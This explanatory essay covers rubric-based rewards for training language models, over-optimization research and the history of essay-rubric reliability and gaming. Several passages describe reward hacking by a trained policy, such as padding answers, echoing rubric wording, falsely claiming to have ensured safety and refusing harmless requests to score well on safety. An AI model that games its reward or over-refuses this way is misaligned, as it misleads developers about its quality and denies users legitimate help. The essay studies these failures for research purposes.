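# Prompt-specific rubrics as reward signals and the ways models game them

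## What is a prompt-specific rubric reward, and why might a model game it?

A prompt-specific rubric is a weighted checklist for judging answers to one prompt. Each item, or criterion, describes something a good answer should include or avoid, and its weight reflects how much that matters. The idea comes from education, where teachers mark essays with rubrics. In the mid-2020s, AI developers began using rubrics to train language models. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer against the checklist, and that score becomes the reward the model is trained to increase. Reinforcement learning had worked best on problems with checkable answers, and rubrics extend it to medical advice, research reports and other open-ended writing. However, the model may be able to raise its score without giving better answers.

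### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities using scores, without needing examples of good answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. A small adjustment to the model's parameters then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with the adjusted policy for hundreds or thousands of steps.

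Many experiments with rubric rewards run this loop with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers: 64 in that first paper, often 16 since. It scores them all and turns each reward r into an "advantage" A:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

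Suppose four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token of the first answer gets the same +1.4, including tokens that had nothing to do with its high score. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, training caps how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

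The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt. *RePO* (2025) points out that if all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a small difference in score as much effect as a large one when it is the only difference in the group. For example, a group in which half the answers score 0.80 and half score 0.85 produces advantages of −1 and +1, exactly like a group in which half score 0 and half score 1. This matters little when the difference is between a right and a wrong sum, but it matters more when the difference is a single line of a checklist.

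### Rewards before rubrics

Mathematics and code suit this loop because a program can do the scoring. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual setup in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For a mathematics problem, the policy must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so a program can compare it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against prepared test cases. Trained with such rewards, one of their models improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition mathematics exam.

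No such program exists for an essay or for advice to a patient. Two good answers may have almost no sentences in common, so there is no one correct text to compare an answer with. An answer can also be accurate but incomplete, or complete but dangerous to follow. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task where a reliable reward is hard to build.

Developers filled this gap in two ways before they turned to rubrics. The older way is a learned preference model, or reward model. People (or another language model) compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train a network to predict these choices and output a score. Such networks tend to learn superficial patterns in the comparisons, such as a preference for longer answers or certain formatting. Guo and colleagues built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers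 similar. Even so, they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final training stage, because they found that training on these rewards for longer could lead the policy to exploit them. They chose not to use learned reward models for mathematics and code.

The other way is to prompt a capable language model to rate each answer, say from 1 to 10. This needs no preference data, but the judge has biases. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, the AI researcher Wolfe notes that judges favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and that they struggle to assess answers to problems they could not solve. Also, no one has written down what separates a 7 from an 8, so a strange rating is hard to dispute or correct.

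### The rubric reward

A rubric puts the standard in writing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, define the reward for an answer as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria in the prompt's rubric, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. With positive weights, the division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria counts no more than one with seven. An automatically checked mathematics problem is the special case with a single criterion, "the final answer is correct". But a program that compares two numbers gives the same verdict every time, whereas a rubric's verdicts come from a language model and can vary. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for scoring with rubrics, describes such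 rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

In explicit aggregation, the judge rules on each criterion separately and this formula combines the rulings into a reward. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, including the importance label for each criterion, and returns one overall grade. Gunjal and colleagues trained models both ways, using a grade from 1 to 10 for the implicit version. Explicit aggregation lets a developer look up which criteria earned a reward, but the developer must fix in advance how many points each is worth. Implicit aggregation lets the judge decide how to weigh the criteria. That may prevent a badly chosen weight from distorting the reward, but it also brings back some of the vagueness that the rubric was meant to remove. The survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026) notes that implicit aggregation hides how much each criterion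 contributed.

Experts or other language models write the criteria. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers published in 2025, physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, nearly ten for each. Writing that many is slow and costly, and Gunjal and colleagues generated most of their rubrics with language models instead. Their RaR-Medicine dataset covers about 20,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question and a reference answer, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum. GPT-4o also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", meaning a common mistake or omission. The reference answers stand in for expert guidance, so a mistake in one can carry over into the rubric. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement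 Learning* (2026), a model gathers outside evidence before it settles on criteria.

A general rubric, by contrast, applies the same criteria to every prompt. The one Gunjal and colleagues used for comparison has four lines, which call for an answer that is free of factual errors, complete, concise and practically useful. These criteria apply to nearly any question, so they don't specify what a correct answer to a particular question contains.

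By 2026 rubric rewards had spread well beyond medicine. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how rubrics went from being used to test finished models to being used to train them. *The Rules of the Game* reports their use for research reports, professional reasoning, image and other multimodal generation, and agents that operate software tools. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list nineteen methods that build on explicit criteria or closely related ideas, eight of which train with GRPO. They also find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four large commercial systems, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek's report describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify, and the GLM-5 report gives criteria for chat and role-playing,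 including creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. The surveys show that companies use rubric rewards, but not how much of the training depends on them, because companies document these practices only in part.

### One rubric in full

An example from the appendix of *Rubrics as Rewards* shows how the scoring works. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. His blood values include a base deficit of −40 (a measure of how far the blood's acid balance is off), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but it is safer to give only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidosis too fast can do harm.

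The table lists the criteria in shortened form. Its last column shows how this short answer scores on each one: "A base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis, so treat cautiously. The full requirement is base deficit × weight × 0.3, which is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours."

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | Essential | 5 | met |
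| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 5 | met |
| Explains that a partial correction comes first, to avoid overcorrection | Important | 4 | not met |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq before the reduced dose | Important | 3 | met |
| Works the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 into the explanation | Important | 3 | not met |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution | Optional | 2 | met |
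| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 | left out |

The positive weights add up to 22, and the short answer meets criteria worth 5 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 15. If we ignore the negative item for simplicity, its reward is 15/22, or 0.68. In their training runs with explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the printed weights with one fixed value per category (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls) and reworded the pitfalls so that avoiding one earned credit. On the six positive items, the short answer would then earn 3.0 out of 4.4, which is also 0.68.

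Adding a sentence that explains why the first dose is so much smaller than the calculated one would raise the short answer's reward to 19/22, or 0.86, and tell the reader something that matters for the patient. Adding a sentence that only repeats the pH, PCO2 and HCO3 from the reader's own question would tell the reader nothing new, but it would still raise the reward to 18/22, or 0.82, if the judge accepted it as working those values into the explanation. If the answers in a GRPO group differed only in whether they included that repetition, training would reinforce the repetition alone. A wrong dose costs only five points, so an answer that got the dose wrong but met every other positive criterion would score 17/22 and beat the short answer.

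The rubric is also lopsided, because an answer can satisfy every item by adding text. All six positive items are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. The pitfall penalizes an omission, so an answer avoids the penalty by adding a sentence. The rubric has no absence criterion, which an answer would meet by leaving something out, such as a false claim or needless material. An answer could invent a drug interaction or run to three pages and lose no points under the formula. The four-line general rubric, though vague, covers both errors and length. The instructions to GPT-4o partly explain the gap. They require each pitfall to begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and they suggest a criterion for brevity only where brevity is valued.

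### Reward hacking and over-optimization

Reciting the blood values is a small case of reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while the quality the developers wanted stays flat or falls. The policy varies its answers at random and training reinforces whatever scores well, so the model need not intend this. The reward is a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly at every step, and this process can uncover any flaw in the proxy. Economists and computer scientists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

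Training on a flawed proxy reward may not lower quality at first. Early in training, the easiest way for a model to raise its score is often to write better answers. Once the easy improvements run out, it can gain more by exploiting flaws in the proxy. True quality then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing, a pattern called over-optimization. Some papers, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), use "over-optimization" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. Keeping the terms separate is useful because a model can hack a reward from the first step, without any early rise in quality.

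Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the classic measurement of the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train and check smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

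They expressed the amount of optimization as a distance d, the square root of a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) of how far the policy's answers have moved from where they started. The simplest method they tried was to draw n answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. For this method the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the selected answers are no better than the ones the policy gave before any optimization. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using up to 1,000 draws per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning a slightly different formula, R = d(α − β log d), fitted best, again with a rise and a fall. Larger proxy models and more training data improved the gold scores. A penalty on distance,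 the same kind of brake that GRPO uses, did not: in their set-up it worked like stopping the training early.

Gao and colleagues observed that true quality eventually fell, rather than levelling off, as proxy reward rose, and they concluded that ordinary noise could not be the only cause. If a proxy were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, choosing high scorers would partly mean choosing lucky ones. Each further point of proxy reward would then bring less than a point of real improvement, but it would never make quality worse. One possible explanation for the decline is systematic error. For example, optimization could lead the policy towards unusual answers for which the proxy is wrong in a consistent direction.

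In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, whichever is smaller. When data is the limit, more of it helps slowly, because doubling the gain requires quadrupling that logarithm, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Moving the policy further than the data supports risks over-optimization.

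Both studies concern learned preference models, and their results don't carry over directly to rubrics. The main reason to hope for less hacking with rubrics is that someone writes the standard down, rather than a model learning it from thousands of comparisons. Length in itself earns no points, and developers can delete a bad criterion when they find one. Wolfe expects detailed rubrics to make judging more reliable and so lower the risk, but *The Rules of the Game* lists the hacking of rubric rewards among the field's open problems.

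Shan and Shao describe what such hacking could look like. A policy might pad its answers to seem complete, refuse harmless requests to score well on safety, or echo the rubric's wording, for instance by claiming to have ensured safety when it has not. They present this list as a synthesis of earlier literature, supported by less evidence than over-optimization in general.

A rubric reward could fail in two ways. The judge may credit an answer with something it does not contain, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the criteria omit part of what makes an answer good. A better judge would help with the first problem but do little for the second. A rubric may close the loopholes of earlier rewards, open new ones, or do both in the same training run, and the rubric score goes up in every case.

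## How consistently do people mark essays with rubrics, and what does their agreement show?

Schools and examining bodies adopted rubrics because markers disagreed. Researchers call the consistency of scores across markers inter-marker reliability, and it has long been low for essays. *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment* (Huot, 2002) traces the complaint to 1912, when Starch and Elliott called essay tests unreliable. In 1941 the College Board, which ran entrance exams for American colleges, dropped essays under wartime pressure to test and enrol students.

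### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a study from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), is the best-known measurement of the disagreement. In it, 53 readers graded 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They were given no common standard, because the aim was to see how educated people grade on their own.

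Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 means that their grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Averaging several readers' grades would have given more consistent results. If every pair of readers correlates at 0.31, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the average grade from ten readers would correlate at about 0.82 with the average from another ten, though few schools can pay ten people to read each essay.

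Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades moved together. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to a single reader. The rest included substantial agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought", which differed in what their members rewarded most: ideas, organization, wording, mechanics (grammar, spelling and punctuation), or "flavour", meaning style and personality. Sharing a profession did little to increase agreement, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

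An earlier and much smaller ETS study, Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), found less division among readers. It analysed 20 readers and 38 essays and found considerable general agreement, with three weak groupings that might have arisen by chance. If the schools are real, though, more careful reading won't remove them, because a reader who rewards ideas and one who rewards spelling can both be careful and still disagree. Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts, and a scoring guide records that decision.

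### Three kinds of scoring guide

By the early 1970s, testing programmes had three established ways of scoring essays. In one of these, holistic scoring, a marker reads the whole essay and gives it a single grade, usually after studying sample essays at each level. This is fast, but Brown points out in *What We Know Now and How We Could Know More* that a holistic score only places an essay relative to others in the same batch, so a 4 this year need not match a 4 next year.

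In analytic scoring, the marker scores each criterion separately and then combines the scores, usually by adding them. Explicit aggregation of a rubric reward is the same procedure with a language model as the marker, while implicit aggregation is closer to holistic scoring, in which the marker considers the criteria together and gives one overall score. HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency that advises on the quality of higher education, describes analytic rubrics as often more accurate for judging individual students and holistic rubrics as easier and cheaper for describing a large population.

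Primary trait scoring is the closest forerunner of the prompt-specific rubric. Richard Lloyd-Jones described it in a chapter of *Evaluating Writing*, edited by Cooper and Odell (1977). The method grew out of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what American pupils can do. For each task, the method's designers asked what the writing had to accomplish and for which reader, then collected sample responses and wrote a guide for that task alone. One task showed pupils a picture of children playing on an overturned boat and asked them to tell a friend about the scene as if they were there. Markers looked at whether the writer took on an imagined point of view and kept it up, through such things as dialogue and control of tense, and gave no credit for general polish in itself.

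A primary trait score showed how far the writer had done what the task demanded, so a persuasive letter and a story no longer had to share one standard of "good writing". However, Lloyd-Jones estimated that preparing the scoring guide for each task took 60 to 80 hours, and the guide was useless for any other. According to *The Reliabilities and The Cost-Efficiencies of Three Methods of Assessment*, a University of Illinois thesis, people generally accepted that analytic scoring was more reliable than holistic scoring, but nobody had yet shown how primary trait scoring compared with either.

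Language models have removed most of that work. Writing rubrics for the roughly 20,000 medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues at 60 hours each would have taken 1.2 million hours, or about 600 years of full-time work for one person. But the hours Lloyd-Jones counted included studying real pupils' responses before deciding what to reward. A model that writes criteria from a question and a reference answer does so without studying any responses first.

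### Do rubrics bring markers together?

The answer depends partly on how a study measures agreement. Many report the share of essays to which two markers gave exactly the same score, or scores within one point of each other. Such figures flatter coarse scales. Suppose two markers each tick a yes/no criterion for 90% of essays, choosing the essays at random. Both will tick 81% of the essays and both will withhold the tick from 1%, so they agree on 82% without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

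κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two markers agreed on 90% of the essays, kappa would be only (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. Raw agreement can also overstate consistency in rubric rewards, because their criteria are mostly yes/no.

Correlation does not detect a constant difference between markers. If one marker always gives 20 points fewer than another, their scores still correlate perfectly. This difference matters a great deal in an exam with a pass mark but hardly at all in GRPO, because deducting the same amount from every answer in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

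Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of 75 studies of scoring rubrics, still the usual starting point, found that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic and topic-specific and come with sample answers or training for markers. In *A review of rubric use in higher education*, Reddy and Andrade (2010) found that studies of marker reliability tend to show that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways. They also called for more rigorous methods and closer attention to reliability and validity.

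The finding about topic-specific rubrics favours prompt-specific ones. A general line such as "develops ideas well" leaves each marker to decide what development means, and Diederich's five schools could each read it differently. "Explains why the first dose is smaller than the calculated one" leaves much less room for interpretation. But educators have objected to specific rubrics on other grounds. In *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, Popham (1997) counted criteria tied to a single task among the main flaws of published rubrics, because they give a teacher no information about the wider skill the task was supposed to sample. A pupil who learns every point on such a list may be no better prepared for the next essay.

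Jonsson and Svingby could conclude much less about validity. A rubric does not in itself make judgments more valid, and most of the studies they reviewed tested whether markers agreed rather than whether the scores measured what people took them to measure. An experiment published three years later shows why this distinction matters.

### A fluent essay that missed the question

For *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) wrote two essays on the same prompt, which asked about the history of economic globalization, its economic, social and political impacts, and the role of information technology in speeding it up. The first essay was fluent and free of errors, but it described globalization only in broad terms, answered no part of the question fully and cited no sources. The second answered every part and used proper sources, but the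 researchers deliberately added 20 spelling, grammar and structural errors.

More than 300 students marked the essays. About half came from education courses, and most of those were already teaching. The others mainly studied business and marketing. Each marked one of the essays twice, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave 25 points each to organization, synthesis of the argument, and understanding of the goals and implications of globalization. It gave 15 to sources and only 10 to mechanics. The table gives the average marks out of 100.

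| Markers | Essay | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Fluent, missed the question | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| Education | Correct, with 20 errors | 72.8 | 58.5 |
| Business | Fluent, missed the question | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| Business | Correct, with 20 errors | 73.1 | 59.2 |

The rubric made markers harsher without making them agree more. The standard deviation of marks rose in all four groups, from between 10 and 13 points to about 14 or 15. The rubric also did not help markers tell the essays apart. Education students favoured the wrong essay by 7 points without the rubric and by more than 9 with it. Business students' 5-point preference for the right essay almost disappeared when they used the rubric. Different people marked the two essays, so these shifts are only suggestive, but a rubric is supposed to shift preferences the other way.

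Rezaei and Lovorn also report marks for single criteria, from a larger pool of markers. On the goals and implications of globalization, the fluent essay, which avoided the question, averaged 18.2 out of 25, while the essay that answered it averaged 16.1. For sources, the fluent essay received 8.7 out of 15 though it cited none, and the properly sourced essay received 9.3. Whether an essay contains a citation is about as objective as a criterion can be. The essays' total marks differed by more than 9 points, but only 2.5 of those points came from mechanics, the criterion that covered the planted errors, and the rest came from criteria that were not about spelling or grammar.

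Several features of the experiment limit how far it generalizes. Almost none of the markers had trained with this rubric, and in discussion afterwards they thought it too broad. It was a general rubric for academic essays, so the results are only weak evidence against a rubric that lists the particular facts an answer should contain. Rezaei and Lovorn used one essay of each type and deliberately set style against content, whereas the two tend to go together in ordinary classrooms. This separation of style and content is less of a limitation when the writer is a language model, since it can produce fluent prose on any subject whether or not it answers the question.

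### One impression, many criteria

Psychologists call this spillover a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences the ratings of others. If a marker likes the prose and therefore scores the other criteria generously, the seven scores reflect one judgment rather than seven separate pieces of evidence.

Markers often decide on a grade before they consult the criteria. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked twelve lecturers from two British universities to think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged each piece as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria at all, and those who did mostly used them to refine, check or justify a grade they had already reached. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, quotes a 1963 description of novice markers who fix the total first and then divide the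 points among the categories to match it. Sadler also reports that criteria that look distinct on paper overlap during marking, so a marker who has scored the first few may find little left in the essay to assess under the rest.

Halo effects can inflate agreement between markers. Two markers impressed by the same elegant prose will give similar marks on every line, which will look like evidence for the rubric if a study measures only consistency. Adding up points can also make markers appear to agree. If one marker gives an essay 5 for argument and 2 for evidence, and another gives it 2 and 5, they report the same total but disagree completely about its strengths. As Sadler notes, many more combinations of marks produce a middling total than a very high or low one, so some totals will match because of arithmetic alone.

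Explicit aggregation, which asks a judge to score one criterion at a time, is a partial defence. It stops the judge from adjusting individual scores to balance the total, but the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so a quality that raises the score on one criterion can also raise it on the next.

### Scores vary more with the task than with the marker

Even markers who agree completely about an essay may learn little about its writer, because people who write well on one topic often write less well on another. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational statistics, separates these sources of variation. Several people each complete several tasks, several markers score all the results, and the analysis estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people (P), from people doing better on some tasks than on others (T), from markers favouring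 particular people (M), and from everything left over (E). The share of variation that reflects lasting differences is then

P / (P + T/t + M/m + E/(t × m))

where t is the number of tasks and m the number of markers. In a well-known study of science and mathematics assessments, Shavelson, Baxter and Gao (1993) found that the task term was the largest source of error and that trained markers contributed little. Studies of writing tests have generally found the same ordering.

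As an invented example, let P be 30, T 50, M 2 and E 18. With one task and one marker, the share is 0.30. Hiring ten markers for the same essay raises it only to 0.37, because T/t is still 50. Setting ten tasks with one marker raises it to 0.77. An exam board that spent its money on getting markers to agree would here be reducing the smallest source of error.

This problem affects a training run with thousands of prompts less than an exam with two essays, but it returns when a developer checks a judge against human markers on a few dozen prompts. Prompt-specific rubrics change the marking standard with each task, so good agreement on one rubric is weak evidence of good agreement on the next.

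### Perfect agreement on the wrong thing

In its guidelines for scoring written responses, ETS calls an assessment valid for its purpose if the inferences people draw from its scores are appropriate, meaningful, useful and backed by evidence. On this view, a score's validity depends on what people infer from it. The same mark might support the inference that a student can spell but not that the student understands globalization.

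Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, identified two general ways such inferences fail. A test can leave out part of the construct (the ability it is meant to measure), which Messick called construct under-representation. It can also reward or punish features unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. In *Scoring Rubric Development*, Moskal and Leydens (2000) apply both ideas by having rubric writers ask whether their criteria cover every important facet of the construct and whether any are irrelevant to it. The bicarbonate rubric described earlier has both problems, because it doesn't penalize false claims and it gives credit for repeating the patient's blood values.

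Agreement between markers protects against neither failure. Suppose a teacher wants to know how well five students argue, and the rubric awards two points for each source cited, up to ten. Two markers apply it without error. A panel of experts with unlimited time then rates the students' arguments.

| Essay | Sources cited | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Quality of argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
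| B | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The markers' scores have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0 with the quality of the argument. Essay D has the best argument but the second-lowest score. The rubric leaves out the quality of the argument and rewards something else. Better markers could not improve the result, because these markers already apply the rubric without mistakes.

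Reliability sets an upper limit on validity. In classical test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. If 0.31 is a fair estimate of the reliability of one of Diederich's readers, that reader's grades could correlate with the true quality of the papers at no more than about 0.56. Raising the reliability to 1 would raise the limit to 1, but it wouldn't necessarily raise the actual correlation. Developers who report that their judge agrees closely with human markers have shown that its scores could measure quality well, but whether they do depends on the rubric's criteria.

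### Can any list of criteria capture quality?

Sadler argues that the problem lies in the method itself, so better lists of criteria will not fix it. For open-ended work, which has no single best response, any list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Published essay rubrics commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from published lists, and that collection was still incomplete. Some essays will therefore have important features that the chosen criteria miss.

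Experienced markers notice that an essay that seems brilliant as a whole may not score top marks on every criterion, and that one that does well on every criterion may be only mediocre. Sometimes they can name the missing criterion, but they can't use it because the teacher has promised students that only the published criteria count. In other cases nobody can put the quality into words, so it couldn't have been included in the rubric. Quality can also depend on how features combine, and a rubric that scores six criteria separately ignores all 15 pairs of them.

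This leads to a demanding test of whether a set of criteria is good enough. No one should be able to find or create work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality.

Sadler does not claim that holistic marking is sound as usually practised. Markers tire, drift towards leniency or severity, and let their opinion of one essay affect the grade of the next. The critique also exempts some technical tasks whose quality depends only on a few measurable properties. Answering a question about a drug dose is closer to such a task than writing an essay is, but the answer must also be safe and clear to the reader.

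In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) extracted 93 passages from 27 publications that criticize rubrics and looked for the evidence behind each claim. They found that, with few exceptions, the evidence was neither direct nor strong, and several critics relied on anecdote or personal experience. Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, summarize the reply to Sadler: the argument that criteria are inherently limited rests mainly on Sadler's own article, which draws on conversations with academics and offers no systematic data. Panadero and Jonsson also found that research tends to contradict the fear that students will merely comply with the criteria, since students use rubrics to understand what teachers expect and to improve their work.

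The reply succeeds against the claim that rubrics usually do harm in classrooms, because nobody has shown how often essays that satisfy a rubric are poor, and the mismatch could be rare. It is weaker against the claim that a finite list leaves things out, which follows from how people make such lists and needs no survey. Much of the defence also depends on what the rubric is for. According to Campbell and Bokhove, the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics formatively, to guide students as they learn, rather than to award a final grade. Panadero and Jonsson blame the distortions of high-stakes testing on the stakes rather than the rubrics.

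A training reward is at the far end of that scale, because every update depends on the score. Reinforcement learning also automates the second half of Sadler's test by searching for work that is strong on the criteria, whether or not it is good. A teacher may see only a few essays in a career that satisfy the rubric but are still poor. A policy trained for long enough is likely to find such answers if they exist and score higher than honest ones.

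## How have writers gamed human markers and automated essay scorers?

For decades, exam takers have looked for poor answers that score well, often with their teachers' help. At first they wrote for human markers who followed a rubric. When testing companies introduced scoring software, exam takers wrote for that too, and researchers began to measure how far a score could rise without the essay improving.

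### Writing to the rubric

By the late 1990s many American states tested pupils' writing with short essays that markers scored against a rubric, and the results had serious consequences for schools. Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, accepts that standardizing these tests makes scoring more reliable and helps officials compare and rank schools, but objects that good writing needs individual expression, which standardized writing lacks. Newkirk (2000) warned that state tests were pushing teachers towards "prompt-and-rubric teaching", which bypasses both the work of composing and a reader's response to it.

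The education researcher George Hillocks gathered fuller evidence in *The Testing Trap* (2002), for which he interviewed more than 300 teachers and administrators in five states. He found that several of the tests entrenched the five-paragraph essay, in which an introduction announces three points, a paragraph covers each one, and a conclusion repeats them. Thomas (2013) cites Hillocks in arguing that high-stakes tests revived this formula along with isolated grammar exercises, and that rubrics came to dictate what students write. Interviews are good evidence of what teachers do and why, but not of how the same pupils would have written without a test.

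Torrance (2007) described something similar among older students in English colleges and workplace training. Teachers spelled out the criteria and coached students until their work met them. This helped students pass, but Torrance argued that "criteria compliance" was coming to replace learning.

Markers can sometimes tell that writers have been coached. Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became the best-known critic of automated scoring, recalls one case in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020). At Brooklyn College, readers found a whole batch of placement essays that used the same linking words in the same order, paragraph by paragraph: "however", "accordingly", "therefore". The readers recognized test preparation because they saw the essays together, though any one of them might have passed as well organized on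 its own.

Length is a cruder way to impress a marker. From 2005 to 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance exam, included a 25-minute essay. *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (Perelman, 2012) combined research reports from the College Board, which runs the SAT, with data from other essays, some from MIT. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variation in human scores for essays with a 25-minute limit. That is a correlation of 0.63 to 0.77, at least twice the correlation between two of Diederich's readers. The share fell to about 20% when writers had an hour and to 10% or less when they had 72 hours. It was 1.7% in a study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words.

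These figures don't prove that padding fools human markers, because fluent writers produce more words in 25 minutes and may also write better. The decline with time has a simple explanation too, since nearly all students with three days to write fill the permitted length, which leaves little variation in length to correlate with scores. Still, a student who knew only the 25-minute figure would have good reason to write as much as possible.

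### Does showing students the rubric improve their work?

Classroom research gives a more favourable picture of writing to a rubric. In a 2023 meta-analysis of experiments, Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues found that students who used rubrics outperformed those who didn't by about 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They found smaller gains in students' confidence and in how well they managed their own learning.

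The main outcome in that meta-analysis was academic performance, which usually means marks on an assignment or test. If the marker uses the criteria that the students were given, higher marks could reflect better work, a closer match to the criteria, or both. In *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, Andrade had two groups of eighth-grade pupils write the same three essays and gave a rubric for each essay to only one group. That group scored higher, on average, on one of the three essays. Its members also tended to name more of the criteria by which teachers judged their writing, knowledge that could help them write better or simply comply with the criteria.

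The classroom results still support using rubrics, because most students who learn that an essay needs evidence will go and find some. Looking for a shortcut takes effort, and a human marker may notice it. The risk of being caught is much lower when the essay is scored by software that can't follow an argument.

### How a feature-based scorer works

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, recognized that a computer could not directly measure a quality such as apt word choice, which he called a "trin". It could measure a "prox", something that tends to accompany the quality, such as the share of words that are not on a list of common ones. Perelman compares a prox to a wall of books in someone's house. The owner is probably well read, but an interior decorator could have bought the books by the foot.

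ETS has used its scorer, e-rater, since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that relies on a small set of features and can apply a single model to every prompt in a test. The table is based on Perelman's 2012 account of what the software counts.

| Quality | What e-rater measures |
|---|---|
| Organization | Number of parts it can identify, such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, with no credit for more than three main points |
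| Development | Average length of those parts in words |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are, and how many letters they have |
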